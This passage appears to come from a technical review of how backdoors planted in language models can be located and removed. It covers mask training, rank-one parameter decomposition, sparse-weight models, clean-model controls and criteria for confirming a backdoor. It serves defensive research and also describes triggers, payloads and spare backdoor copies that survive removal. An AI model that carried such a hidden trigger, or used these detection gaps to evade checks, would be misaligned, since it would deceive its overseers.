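As with SafeSeek, stopping the backdoor took fewer units than reproducing it. Ablating the top 1.2% to 6.8% of the added units, depending on the model, eliminated the payload on the test prompts, although the subnetworks that met both conditions were larger. In a related experiment, Masiak and colleagues confined a backdoor to a known group of units and kept only the highest-ranked of those units. The payload appeared almost every time with the top 10 to 30 units, but less often as they restored more of the group, so some of the restored units must suppress it. Such suppression could also explain how SafeSeek's clean subnetwork can contain a working backdoor subnetwork without producing the payload.

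How much removing the backdoor harmed ordinary answers depended on where the additions were. In gemma-2-2b models with TopKLoRA in every layer, ablating the backdoor left the quality of ordinary answers at 3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for models that Masiak and colleagues had trained in the same way without poison. When all the additions were in one layer, quality fell from 2.78 to 1.66, probably because the backdoor and the useful training had to share the same few units. TopKLoRA has to be used during fine-tuning, so it cannot be applied to a finished model from elsewhere. It also requires knowing the trigger, because the ranking depends on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the trigger is present.

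## Splitting the weights into parts and finding those an input uses

Mask training can only choose among the units the architecture defines, such as neurons. If a backdoor is spread across many neurons that the model also uses for ordinary behaviour, no mask over neurons can separate the backdoor from that behaviour. Parameter decomposition methods try to find better units within the weight matrices.

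### Why neurons and heads may be the wrong units

In the toy network of the previous section, one neuron carried only the trigger signal. Suppose instead that two neurons carry both signals. An ordinary feature of the input sets their activations to (1, 1), and the trigger sets them to (1, −1). The next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the ordinary feature produces (4, 4), the trigger produces (2, −2), and the two together produce (6, 2). Switching off the first neuron changes the response to the ordinary feature from (4, 4) to (1, 3), and switching off the second changes it to (3, 1). In both cases the trigger still has an effect.

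The matrix can also be written as a sum, with a semicolon between the rows:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first matrix on the right gives zero for the trigger, and the second gives zero for the ordinary feature. Subtracting the second from the weights leaves the response to the ordinary feature at (4, 4), whether or not the trigger is present. Splitting the weights this way therefore separates the backdoor from the ordinary behaviour, which splitting them by neuron cannot do.

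A behaviour can also be spread across several attention heads. Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as responsible for the behaviour. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found such a head in a four-layer model, but several other heads in the same layer also attended to recent tokens. They traced the behaviour in all of these heads to a single pair of parts, one in each of the two matrices that determine where the heads attend. Removing the interaction between the two parts destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately. Masking the heads themselves would also have removed everything else they do.

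### Rank-one parts

Both matrices in the sum above have rank one, so each can be built from two vectors, *U* and *V*. On activations *x*, a part outputs *U* multiplied by the number *V*·*x*, so *V* determines which direction in the activations the part responds to, and *U* determines the direction of its output. For the trigger's part, both vectors are (1, −1), and *V*·*x* is 2 for the trigger and 0 for the ordinary feature.

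Parameter decomposition writes every weight matrix in this form:

*W* = Σ *U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ + Δ

The remainder Δ is whatever the parts leave out, so the parts and Δ always add up to the original matrix. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, because a network may store more mechanisms in a layer than the layer has neurons.

A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, and training has to pick one. In the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), an auxiliary network examines the model's activations and assigns each part an importance *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1 at every token. The model then runs with altered weights:

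*W*′ = Σ *m*ᵢ*U*ᵢ*V*ᵢᵀ + *m*_Δ Δ, where *g*ᵢ ≤ *m*ᵢ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ *m*_Δ ≤ 1

A part with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while Δ and any part with an importance of 0 may run at any strength. Training adjusts the vectors and the auxiliary network to keep the model's output close to the original, measured by the same divergence that SafeSeek uses. One penalty pushes the importances down, and another penalizes parts that are often important, which discourages one part from serving several unrelated purposes. These importances change from token to token, whereas a trained mask over neurons is fixed for a whole set of examples.

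In the first version of the idea, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each part was as large as the whole network and took as much memory. APD also estimated the importance of parts from gradients, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) argues that such estimates are often poor. That paper's method, SPD, introduced the rank-one parts and tested importance by weakening the other parts at random. With VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a 67-million-parameter language model except the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposition had 9,972 parts in use, and the average token needed 205 of them, or about 2%.

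### Why the ablations are adversarial

VPD requires that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, which is much stricter than requiring that they can all be removed at once. Two active parts that push the output in opposite directions can be removed together without any visible effect. A decomposition could also pass the weaker test by having a separate part for every training example, which gives the right output for that example and is marked as unimportant everywhere else. It would reproduce the model perfectly without showing how the model works. Switching on a few of the supposedly unimportant parts would reveal the problem, because they would interfere with the output.

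There are far too many combinations to try them all, so VPD samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for harmful ones, adjusting the values *m*ᵢ within their permitted ranges to make the output as wrong as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues show that extraction without this search can miss parts that matter. Given "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of parts that preserved this prediction and found six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895 when they ran alone. The six parts had sensible roles, with some carrying the information that a princess is female and others recognising the verb and favouring a pronoun. But when an adversarial search chose the strengths of the remaining parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts were enough to promote "her", but they didn't include the parts that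 suppress competing predictions. Repeating the extraction with adversarial ablations produced a set of 150 parts, for which the worst-case probability was 0.443.

In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. For example, the backdoor subnetwork that Yu and colleagues extracted with SafeSeek produces the payload on its own, but rarely when the rest of the clean subnetwork is also active. It therefore fails the stricter requirement, unless the few neurons missing from the clean subnetwork are decisive.

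VPD only partly meets its own requirement. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an extensive search can add up many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

It is also unclear how well VPD works in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three models. They showed a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked for the odd one out. It chose correctly 37% of the time for parts from GPT-2 small and 22% for parts from Qwen-3-8B, where guessing gives 20%. In Qwen, removing the VPD parts most closely linked to a chosen feature was no more selective than removing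 random parts. Their own method, which ties each part to a feature of the activations, reached 57% on the first test and was 6.7 times as selective as random removal on the second. VPD was the baseline in this comparison, so its inventors might have got better results from it, but the findings are a reason not to assume that it scales.

### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

Someone investigating a suspected backdoor does not need every part of the model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a version of VPD that extracts only the parts used on chosen inputs. It trains on a target stream, which contains the inputs to explain, and a non-target stream, which is a sample of the model's original training text.

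On target inputs, the adversarial search may weaken or remove the remainder Δ, so the rank-one parts have to reproduce the model's output without relying on it. On non-target inputs, Δ is always fully on. The importance penalty applies to both the target and non-target streams, with double weight on the non-target one, but never to Δ. Any mechanism that only the non-target text uses therefore ends up in Δ, where it incurs no penalty. The same penalty pushes the rank-one parts to interfere as little as possible with non-target text.

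In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs and recovered exactly the three mechanisms that process them, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. They then targeted CSS, the language that styles web pages, in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. With only those parts, the model still predicted CSS roughly as the original did, with a divergence of about 0.6. On other languages the divergence was 2 or more, and the model tended to repeat a single word, such as "the" in English text.

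They could not remove the model's knowledge of CSS by subtracting all 1,638 parts, because many of them also serve other text. Instead, they shortlisted parts that were often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such parts individually made the model worse at CSS and did not change its performance on the other languages. A defender who looks for the parts used on triggered prompts should also expect to find some that serve other text, since the model has to read the rest of the prompt as well as the trigger.

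The experiment that most resembles a backdoor uses two conventional lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Because programmers write them the same way each time, a model learns to complete each fixed phrase with a fixed abbreviation. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model, targeting only these two prompts, and found 248 parts. Some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. Removing the specific parts eliminated both completions but left the model's predictions on other text almost identical, with a divergence below 0.01.

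They also exchanged the output vectors *U* in two pairs of parts in the tenth layer, leaving the input vectors *V* alone. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and it still predicted "np" and "pd" normally in unrelated contexts. The decomposition's training had not rewarded this, so it is good evidence that the parts correspond to something the model uses. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised phrases are an easy case. A trigger that is a set phrase might be similar, but a writing style used as a trigger probably would not be.

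### Why the target inputs are not enough

Decomposing the model on the target inputs alone would be simpler. Christensen and Smith (2025) did this in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* when they applied SPD to GPT-2 small. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried it on the numpy and pandas prompts for comparison. The resulting parts reproduced the model's answers to the two prompts, but removing any of them severely disturbed its predictions on other text.

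The two-neuron example shows why. A decomposition trained only on the trigger, (1, −1), must contain a part that turns it into (2, −2). The correct part does this, but so does a false part with *V* = (1, 0) and *U* = (2, −2), which responds only to the first neuron. On the ordinary feature, (1, 1), the correct part outputs zero and the false one outputs (2, −2), so subtracting the false part changes the model's response from (4, 4) to (2, 6). Telling the two parts apart therefore requires the ordinary feature. In a real model, a handful of prompts covers very few of the thousands of possible directions, and the parts can take arbitrary values in the rest.

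A defender who decomposes a model only on suspect inputs may therefore reproduce the payload faithfully but still be unable to remove it safely. They also can't learn much by checking where else the parts are active, because the activity on other inputs is arbitrary too. They need clean text as well, which is usually much easier to find than triggered prompts. This text probably does not have to be perfectly clean. The general text in Vigouroux and Sharkey's non-target stream presumably contained some numpy imports, since these are common in Python code. However, they sampled this stream from the model's own training data, which the publishers of many models keep private, and did not test a substitute.

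The choice of target inputs also affects what the parts mean, because mechanisms that are always active together on those inputs can merge into one part. In the four-layer model, the targeted decomposition found 77 parts for the two import prompts, whereas the same prompts use 1,708 parts of the full decomposition. If every suspect input contained the same trigger and the same payload, recognising the trigger and producing the payload might merge into one part. A small number of parts is therefore not evidence that a backdoor is simple. The method can also miss a mechanism that duplicates another, because the spare copy can go into Δ.

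### Models with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues trained models whose neurons would be easier to separate, instead of searching for better units in a finished model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one mechanism over many neurons.

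For each of 20 simple Python tasks, they then used mask training to extract the smallest circuit that performed well enough. The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 units and 9 connections, few enough to follow completely. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second's to the current position, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

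The four main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that one could understand it without any examples of the task. That would help a defender who does not know the trigger, because they could follow an unexplained detector's connections to the output. But in a circuit that counts nested brackets, 6 components have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without examples.

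A sparse model's circuits are a sixteenth of the usual size, but the model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as an ordinary model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

For models that already exist, they train a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In a preliminary test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. But a sparse copy trained on clean text would probably lack the backdoor, because its training would not require it to imitate the response to the trigger.

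Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, get sparse connections with less compute. They approximate a trained weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, which again gives a sum of rank-one parts, each connected to only a few inputs and outputs. They applied this to a single matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model and to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. By default, the approximation is most accurate for activations from a sample of text, so if the sample doesn't contain the trigger, the approximation may be least accurate for the trigger. A second version uses only the weights and treats all directions equally, which avoids this bias but gives larger errors on ordinary text.

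### What a test on a backdoor would have to measure

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of parameter decomposition or weight-sparse training on a planted backdoor. The closest experiment uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts ordered by size. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applied it to the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. The method monitored how closely activations aligned with the largest parts and flagged any input outside the usual range. Across nine combinations of trigger and training method, it caught 93 to 100% of triggered uses with fewer than 1% false alarms. Decomposing the weights directly, without a base model to subtract, gave results that varied from perfect to almost random.

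Parts that flag triggered inputs do not necessarily cause the payload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the response of a model's early layers to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%, so the backdoor hardly depended on the weights that revealed its trigger.

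To test targeted decomposition, researchers could take a small model that has already been decomposed and fine-tune one copy on poisoned data and another on the same data without the poison. They would then decompose both copies, with triggered prompts as the target and clean text as the non-target stream. The unpoisoned copy is essential because, in the numpy experiment, decomposition also found highly specific parts for a phrase that nobody had planted. Finding such parts for a trigger phrase therefore proves little unless the unpoisoned copy lacks them.

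The researchers would test sufficiency by measuring the attack success rate with only the extracted parts running, and again while an adversarial search varied the strength of all the other parts. They would test necessity by subtracting the parts that are active on triggered prompts but rarely on clean ones, then measuring the attack success rate and clean accuracy on new prompts. As a baseline, they would subtract the same number of random parts. SafeSeek's removal of the refusal backdoor from Llama is a benchmark for these results, although Llama is a much larger model. They would also count the parts active on both triggered and clean prompts to see whether rank-one parts separate the backdoor from ordinary behaviour better than neurons do.

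The researchers could then make the task more realistic by diluting the target stream with clean prompts until the decomposition no longer found the backdoor. In the extreme case, neither stream contains the trigger, so no input would require a part for the backdoor. Its weights could remain in Δ, mixed with everything else the target inputs do not use.

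## Checking that an extracted subnetwork is the real mechanism

A subnetwork that reproduces the payload may not be what produces it in the full model. The search may have assembled the subnetwork from parts that normally do something else, or found only one of two copies of the mechanism. The result may also depend on the search settings, or on a difference between triggered and clean inputs that has nothing to do with a backdoor. A subnetwork with any of these problems can still pass a sufficiency test, so a defender needs further tests to catch them.

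### Masks can create a behaviour

Choosing which weights to keep can give a network an ability it never had, even though no weight changes. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on image classifiers with random weights. The method scores each weight, keeps the highest-scoring 30% in each layer, and adjusts the scores with the straight-through estimator, as SafeSeek does. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a subnetwork of an untrained network classified 73.3% of images correctly, as well as a conventionally trained network of about the subnetwork's size.

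This is possible because a network has so many subnetworks. If each of *S* subnetworks has a tiny probability *q* of performing well, the probability that none does is roughly (1 − *q*)^*S*, which approaches zero as *S* grows. There are about a trillion ways to choose which of just 40 units to keep, so even if only one in a billion worked, about a thousand would. In smaller experiments, Ramanujan and colleagues got the best accuracy when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range in which the number of possible subnetworks is largest.

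*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version. For any target network with bounded weights, a random network with twice as many layers and enough neurons in each almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates the target to any desired accuracy. The proof rebuilds the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input *x* by 0.6. Among many random neurons, one probably has an incoming weight near 0.75 and an outgoing weight near 0.8, so it passes on about 0.6*x* when *x* is positive. Another probably has weights near −0.75 and −0.8, so it does the same when *x* is negative. The mask keeps these two neurons and drops the rest. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), later work showed that the random network needs only a logarithmic factor of extra neurons for each target weight.

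Masking random weights can also produce a working transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) made all the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to a single layer of random weights. With a pretrained embedding layer, which converts words to activations, the model reached 98% of a trained transformer's translation score on one dataset and 92% on another.

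Masks over whole neurons have less freedom than masks over individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that, in a random network with one hidden layer, masking neurons is only as powerful as training the output weights on top of random neurons, which cannot efficiently approximate even one ordinary neuron. SafeSeek masks neurons, so it is less likely than a weight mask to create a behaviour the model did not already have. But it searches a trained model, whose neurons are much better building blocks than random ones.

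A search can find a false backdoor even in the toy network without its trigger unit. That network has only *h*₁ and *h*₂, with *s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. Suppose an investigator wrongly suspects that *x*₂ = 1 is a trigger for class B. Without a mask, the network puts only one of the two inputs with *x*₂ = 1 in class B. The mask {*h*₂} puts both in class B and leaves the inputs with *x*₂ = 0 in class A, which looks like a perfect backdoor. The mask produces this result by switching off *h*₁, which normally opposes *h*₂. In a language model, a search could similarly produce refusals by switching off the components that normally suppress them.

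### Repeating the search on a clean model

To find out how much the search can create, one can run it with the same settings on a model that lacks the behaviour. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did this while investigating what the language model BERT had learned about grammar. They trained a mask over its neurons, along with a small output layer, to perform three tasks. They then repeated the procedure on a copy of BERT whose processing layers they had reset to random values, and on a copy whose embeddings they had reset as well. The scores are percentages:

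| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The subnetwork for parts of speech has the highest score but is the weakest evidence about BERT's layers, because the same search did almost as well when those layers were random. A word's part of speech depends largely on the word itself, so the embeddings supply most of the answer. For parsing, the 33-point gap between trained and random layers is good evidence that the trained layers contain something relevant. The subnetworks were also concentrated in particular layers of trained BERT, but spread evenly across layers in the copy with random layers.

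Cao, Sanh and Rush also reduced the mask to 72 entries, one for each weight matrix, and scores for part-of-speech tagging and parsing remained high. A 72-bit mask has little room to encode a task, so limiting the number of mask entries is another safeguard, although masking larger units makes it harder to separate one behaviour from another.

A model with randomly reset weights is too lenient a control for a backdoor, because it cannot write a coherent refusal. A better control is a model with the same training except for the poisoned examples. The defender trains a mask on each model to produce the payload on prompts with the suspected trigger, then compares how many neurons each model needs. If the suspect model needs 50 and the clean model needs 5,000, the suspect model probably contains a mechanism that the clean one lacks. If both need about 50, the search can produce the payload using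 neurons that ordinary training produces, so the subnetwork is not evidence of a backdoor.

The clean model is often unavailable, in which case a defender can use the base model from before fine-tuning, provided it is not also under suspicion. The defender can also train masks on the suspect model to produce the payload in response to arbitrary phrases that have no such effect in the full model. If these masks are as small and reliable as the one for the suspected trigger, the mask search is creating the connection between phrase and payload.

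### A spare copy of the backdoor

A search for the smallest subnetwork has a reason to leave out part of a backdoor if the model has more than it needs. Suppose the backdoored toy network has a fourth hidden unit, *h*₄ = relu(*t*), which duplicates *h*₃:

*s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 5*h*₃ − 5*h*₄

| Units removed | Clean inputs classified as before (of 4) | Triggered inputs put in class B (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
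| none | 4 | 4 |
| *h*₃ | 4 | 4 |
| *h*₄ | 4 | 4 |
| *h*₃ and *h*₄ | 4 | 1 |

Either *h*₃ or *h*₄ alone can produce the payload, so the size penalty makes the search keep one and drop the other. If the defender then deletes the unit the search kept, the backdoor works exactly as before. Ranking units by the effect of ablating them one at a time is even worse, because removing either unit changes nothing and both look irrelevant.

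A defender can test whether the extracted subnetwork is necessary by removing it. If the payload still appears, another part of the model can produce it. The defender can then search what is left, remove what they find, and repeat until the attack success rate falls to that of a clean model. Models may also have backups that nobody planted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier research showing that some attention heads contribute more when researchers ablate the important ones.

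Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether targeted decomposition misses duplicate mechanisms. They built a small transformer with two attention layers that copies a number from one position to another. During training they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each learned to do the copying alone. They then removed individual parts from the full model and, separately, from the extracted circuit running alone. If a part has a duplicate that the circuit lacks, removing that part should do little harm in the full model but clear harm in the circuit.

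The test showed that the decomposition had missed many of the copying parts. It found no sign of missing mechanisms on the numpy and pandas prompts, but preliminary evidence of missing mechanisms on CSS. The test applies only to the small fraction of parts whose removal has almost no effect in the full model but a measurable effect in the circuit. A part with only a partial backup fails the first condition. For a suspected backdoor, measuring the attack success rate after removal is simpler and covers the whole subnetwork at once.

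### Scores that depend on the test

A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces a behaviour of the full model, usually expressed as a percentage. One of the best-known circuits, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that this circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

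Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in slightly different ways. They ablated connections instead of whole components, replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, or ablated every position in the text instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave faithfulness scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

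A circuit's score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing by the full model's score. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. The second prompt dominates because the full model had almost no preference to recover. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that extremely poor scores on individual prompts often come from such weak preferences in the full model rather than from a defect in the circuit. The attack success rate avoids this problem because it does not divide by the full model's score.

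The value used to replace an ablated activation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its mechanism was known exactly. It calculates the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every input, so replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing and the connection looks unnecessary. If the activation is set to zero instead, the position information is lost and the connection looks essential. Three search methods that had seemed imperfect recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers evaluated them with the same kind of ablation the methods used.

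For a backdoor, taking the replacement values from the same prompt without the trigger isolates the parts of the model that respond to the trigger. Using zeros instead also includes the parts that generate the payload, many of which the model may use for other text. Both subnetworks can be useful, so a defender who reports a "backdoor subnetwork" needs to specify which one they found.

The test should also keep only what the search selected. Some evaluations of connection masks keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

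### Several subnetworks for one behaviour

Many different subnetworks can pass the same sufficiency test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the sparsest circuits did not single out one explanation.

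These counts overstate the difficulty for a defender because they include every circuit that works on its own. In the original toy network, four of the eight masks produce the payload on every triggered input, but all four contain *h*₃, and removing *h*₃ stops the backdoor. Requiring every unit in a circuit to be necessary can therefore rule out many candidates.

In larger models, the search settings strongly affect which circuit is found. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for the name-completion circuit with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 gave a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The behaviour was mainly in the early layers in about 48% of the circuits and in the late layers in 44%. Much of the variation came from differences in circuit size, but pairs of equal size still differed in the layers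 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

Mahale also reduced each circuit to a short description of its size and main layers. The descriptions disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. Using the same evaluation metric throughout lowered this to 59.4%, more than fixing any other setting did. Fixing the random seed, which determined only the choice of prompts, lowered it by 0.1 points. The choice of prompts may still matter, because such coarse descriptions can hide changes in individual connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts, especially in larger models.

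Circuits with different connections may do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from similar words shared on average only 39% of their combined connections. Yet in all but the smallest model, the connections common to most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable subnetworks.

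Mahale disputes this for the name-completion circuits, because they tended to be right on different prompts and agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. But the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so they barely performed the task. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so their few errors mostly fell on different prompts. This is weak evidence that the working circuits used different mechanisms. A defender should therefore compare what two subnetworks do, by testing each on the other's prompts, before drawing conclusions from a difference in their units.

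Combining many extractions can make the result more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that repeats the search on 1,000 randomly reduced versions of the data. Across 40 runs with different seeds, the overlap between circuits exceeded 95% even for the least stable of 100 ImageNet classes. However, a search may build the same artificial subnetwork every time, so even a stable result should be compared with one from a clean model.

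### Inputs that differ in more than the trigger

A trigger makes a prompt longer, may introduce rare words, and sometimes alters the whole style. Any of these changes can alter the extracted subnetwork. Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small matched singular and plural verbs to their subjects. The test sentences fell into two groups according to their wording, and the circuits for one group barely overlapped with those for the other. Rewriting a prompt as a poem might therefore change which subnetwork a model uses, even if the model has no backdoor.

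Rare words matter here because attackers often choose them as triggers. In four of the five models that Makou and colleagues studied, rarer words gave larger circuits, for instance 4.9% of all connections compared with 4.1% for the most common words. These larger circuits don't necessarily mean that the models have extra machinery for rare words. When the researchers added the connections specific to one group of words to a shared core, performance on the other groups improved by 81% to 97% as much as on that group.

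Their experiment is a good example for a backdoor investigation to follow. They used only lowercase words that the tokenizer encodes as single tokens, and matched the groups for word length. The altered prompts used for ablation contained words as rare as those in the original prompts. They extracted every circuit with a threshold chosen on a mixed sample of words, repeated each extraction with three new sets of prompts, and compared each circuit with 100 random ones of the same size.

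They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt that worked much like a trigger. With one cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt, and with the other it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. The tests found differences in both the structure and function of the circuits in six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the rules relied on different components.

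For a suspected trigger of three Latin words, the defender could collect 50 other three-word Latin sequences of similar rarity and the same token count. They would insert each sequence at the same place in the same prompts, run the same extraction, and record a measure chosen in advance, such as the share of units outside the clean subnetwork. If the suspected trigger were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 51 chance, about 2%, of giving the highest value. But a defender who tested 1,000 harmless candidates would expect about 20 to score highest by chance, so they would need more control phrases or a second test on fresh prompts.

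Harmless phrases do not control for the payload itself, because refusing a request may take fewer units than answering it, whatever caused the refusal. The defender also needs prompts that lead to the same output for an ordinary reason, as Antoun and colleagues had with their translation requests. For a refusal backdoor, these could be harmful requests that the model would refuse anyway. Units that matter for triggered refusals but not for ordinary ones are better candidates for the part that recognises the trigger.

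### When to call it a backdoor

It would be reasonable to say that a backdoor has been found if the following results hold on prompts that played no part in the extraction:

1. **The behaviour is real.** The full model produces the payload with the suspected trigger and rarely with matched harmless phrases.
2. **The subnetwork is sufficient.** It produces the payload alone under a stated type of ablation, and continues to do so as the defender restores other parts of the model.
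3. **The same subnetwork is necessary.** Removing it lowers the attack success rate to about the level in a clean model and largely preserves clean accuracy, while removing equally many random units does not. SafeSeek's results do not meet this condition, because the removed neurons were mostly different ones.
4. **The search did not create it.** With the same settings, the search fails on a model without the poisoned data or needs far more units there.
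5. **The result is repeatable.** New seeds and prompts give subnetworks that work on each other's inputs, even if they do not contain exactly the same units.

If the search finds nothing, the defender should plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and check that the same search finds it. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the model is clean or the search is too weak.

A defender who only wants to disable a known backdoor needs less evidence, because a large drop in attack success with little loss of clean accuracy is useful whatever the mechanism. The comparison with a clean model matters most for showing that someone planted the behaviour, since a model can also learn an accidental shortcut from ordinary data. However, the defender needs to know which training examples to leave out to make that comparison.

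## Whether a backdoor shares components with ordinary behaviour

Comparing subnetworks works best when a backdoor has its own components. These appear in the subnetwork for triggered inputs but not in the one for clean inputs, and a defender can remove them without harming normal behaviour. If the trigger works through components that clean inputs also need, the comparison may reveal nothing, and removing those components harms normal behaviour. There is evidence for both cases, although the experiments did not all measure the same thing.

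### A trigger that uses an ordinary neuron

In the original toy network, the trigger had a neuron to itself. Suppose instead that it enters through *h*₂, which clean inputs also use:

*h*₁ = relu(*x*₁), *h*₂ = relu(*x*₂ + 5*t*)

*s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The score *s* is the same as in the original network for every input, so no test of behaviour can tell the two networks apart. The possible masks, however, give different results:

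| Neurons kept | Clean inputs classified as before (of 4) | Triggered inputs put in class B (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁, *h*₂ | 4 | 4 |
| *h*₁ | 3 | 0 |
| *h*₂ | 3 | 4 |
| none | 3 | 0 |

The network needs both neurons for clean inputs but only *h*₂ for triggered ones, so no neuron is unique to the trigger. Deleting *h*₂ stops the payload, but the network then outputs A for every input, which is wrong for the clean input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1.

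The comparison succeeds if the units are single weights. The network has five weights, one on each of the three inputs and one on each neuron's contribution to the score. Behaviour on clean inputs depends on all of them except the weight of 5 on *t*, because *t* is always 0 there. Behaviour on triggered inputs depends only on that weight and the one that carries *h*₂ into the score. The weight on *t* is therefore unique to the trigger, and setting it to zero restores normal behaviour on all eight inputs.

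The size of the activation also reveals the trigger, since *h*₂ is 0 or 1 on clean inputs and 5 or 6 on triggered ones. Adding 5 to *h*₂ on a clean input produces the payload, and subtracting 5 on a triggered input removes it. A single neuron can therefore turn a backdoor on or off even when ordinary behaviour also uses that neuron.

### Language heads in the Gaperon models

Most of the evidence for sharing comes from the Gaperon models, which learned harmless language-switching triggers during pretraining. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attention heads that respond to a trigger are the ones that normally set the output language. To find the trigger heads, they gave the model English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much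 this raised the probability of a French or German continuation. To find the language heads, they left out the trigger and replaced a head's output on English text with its average on French or German text.

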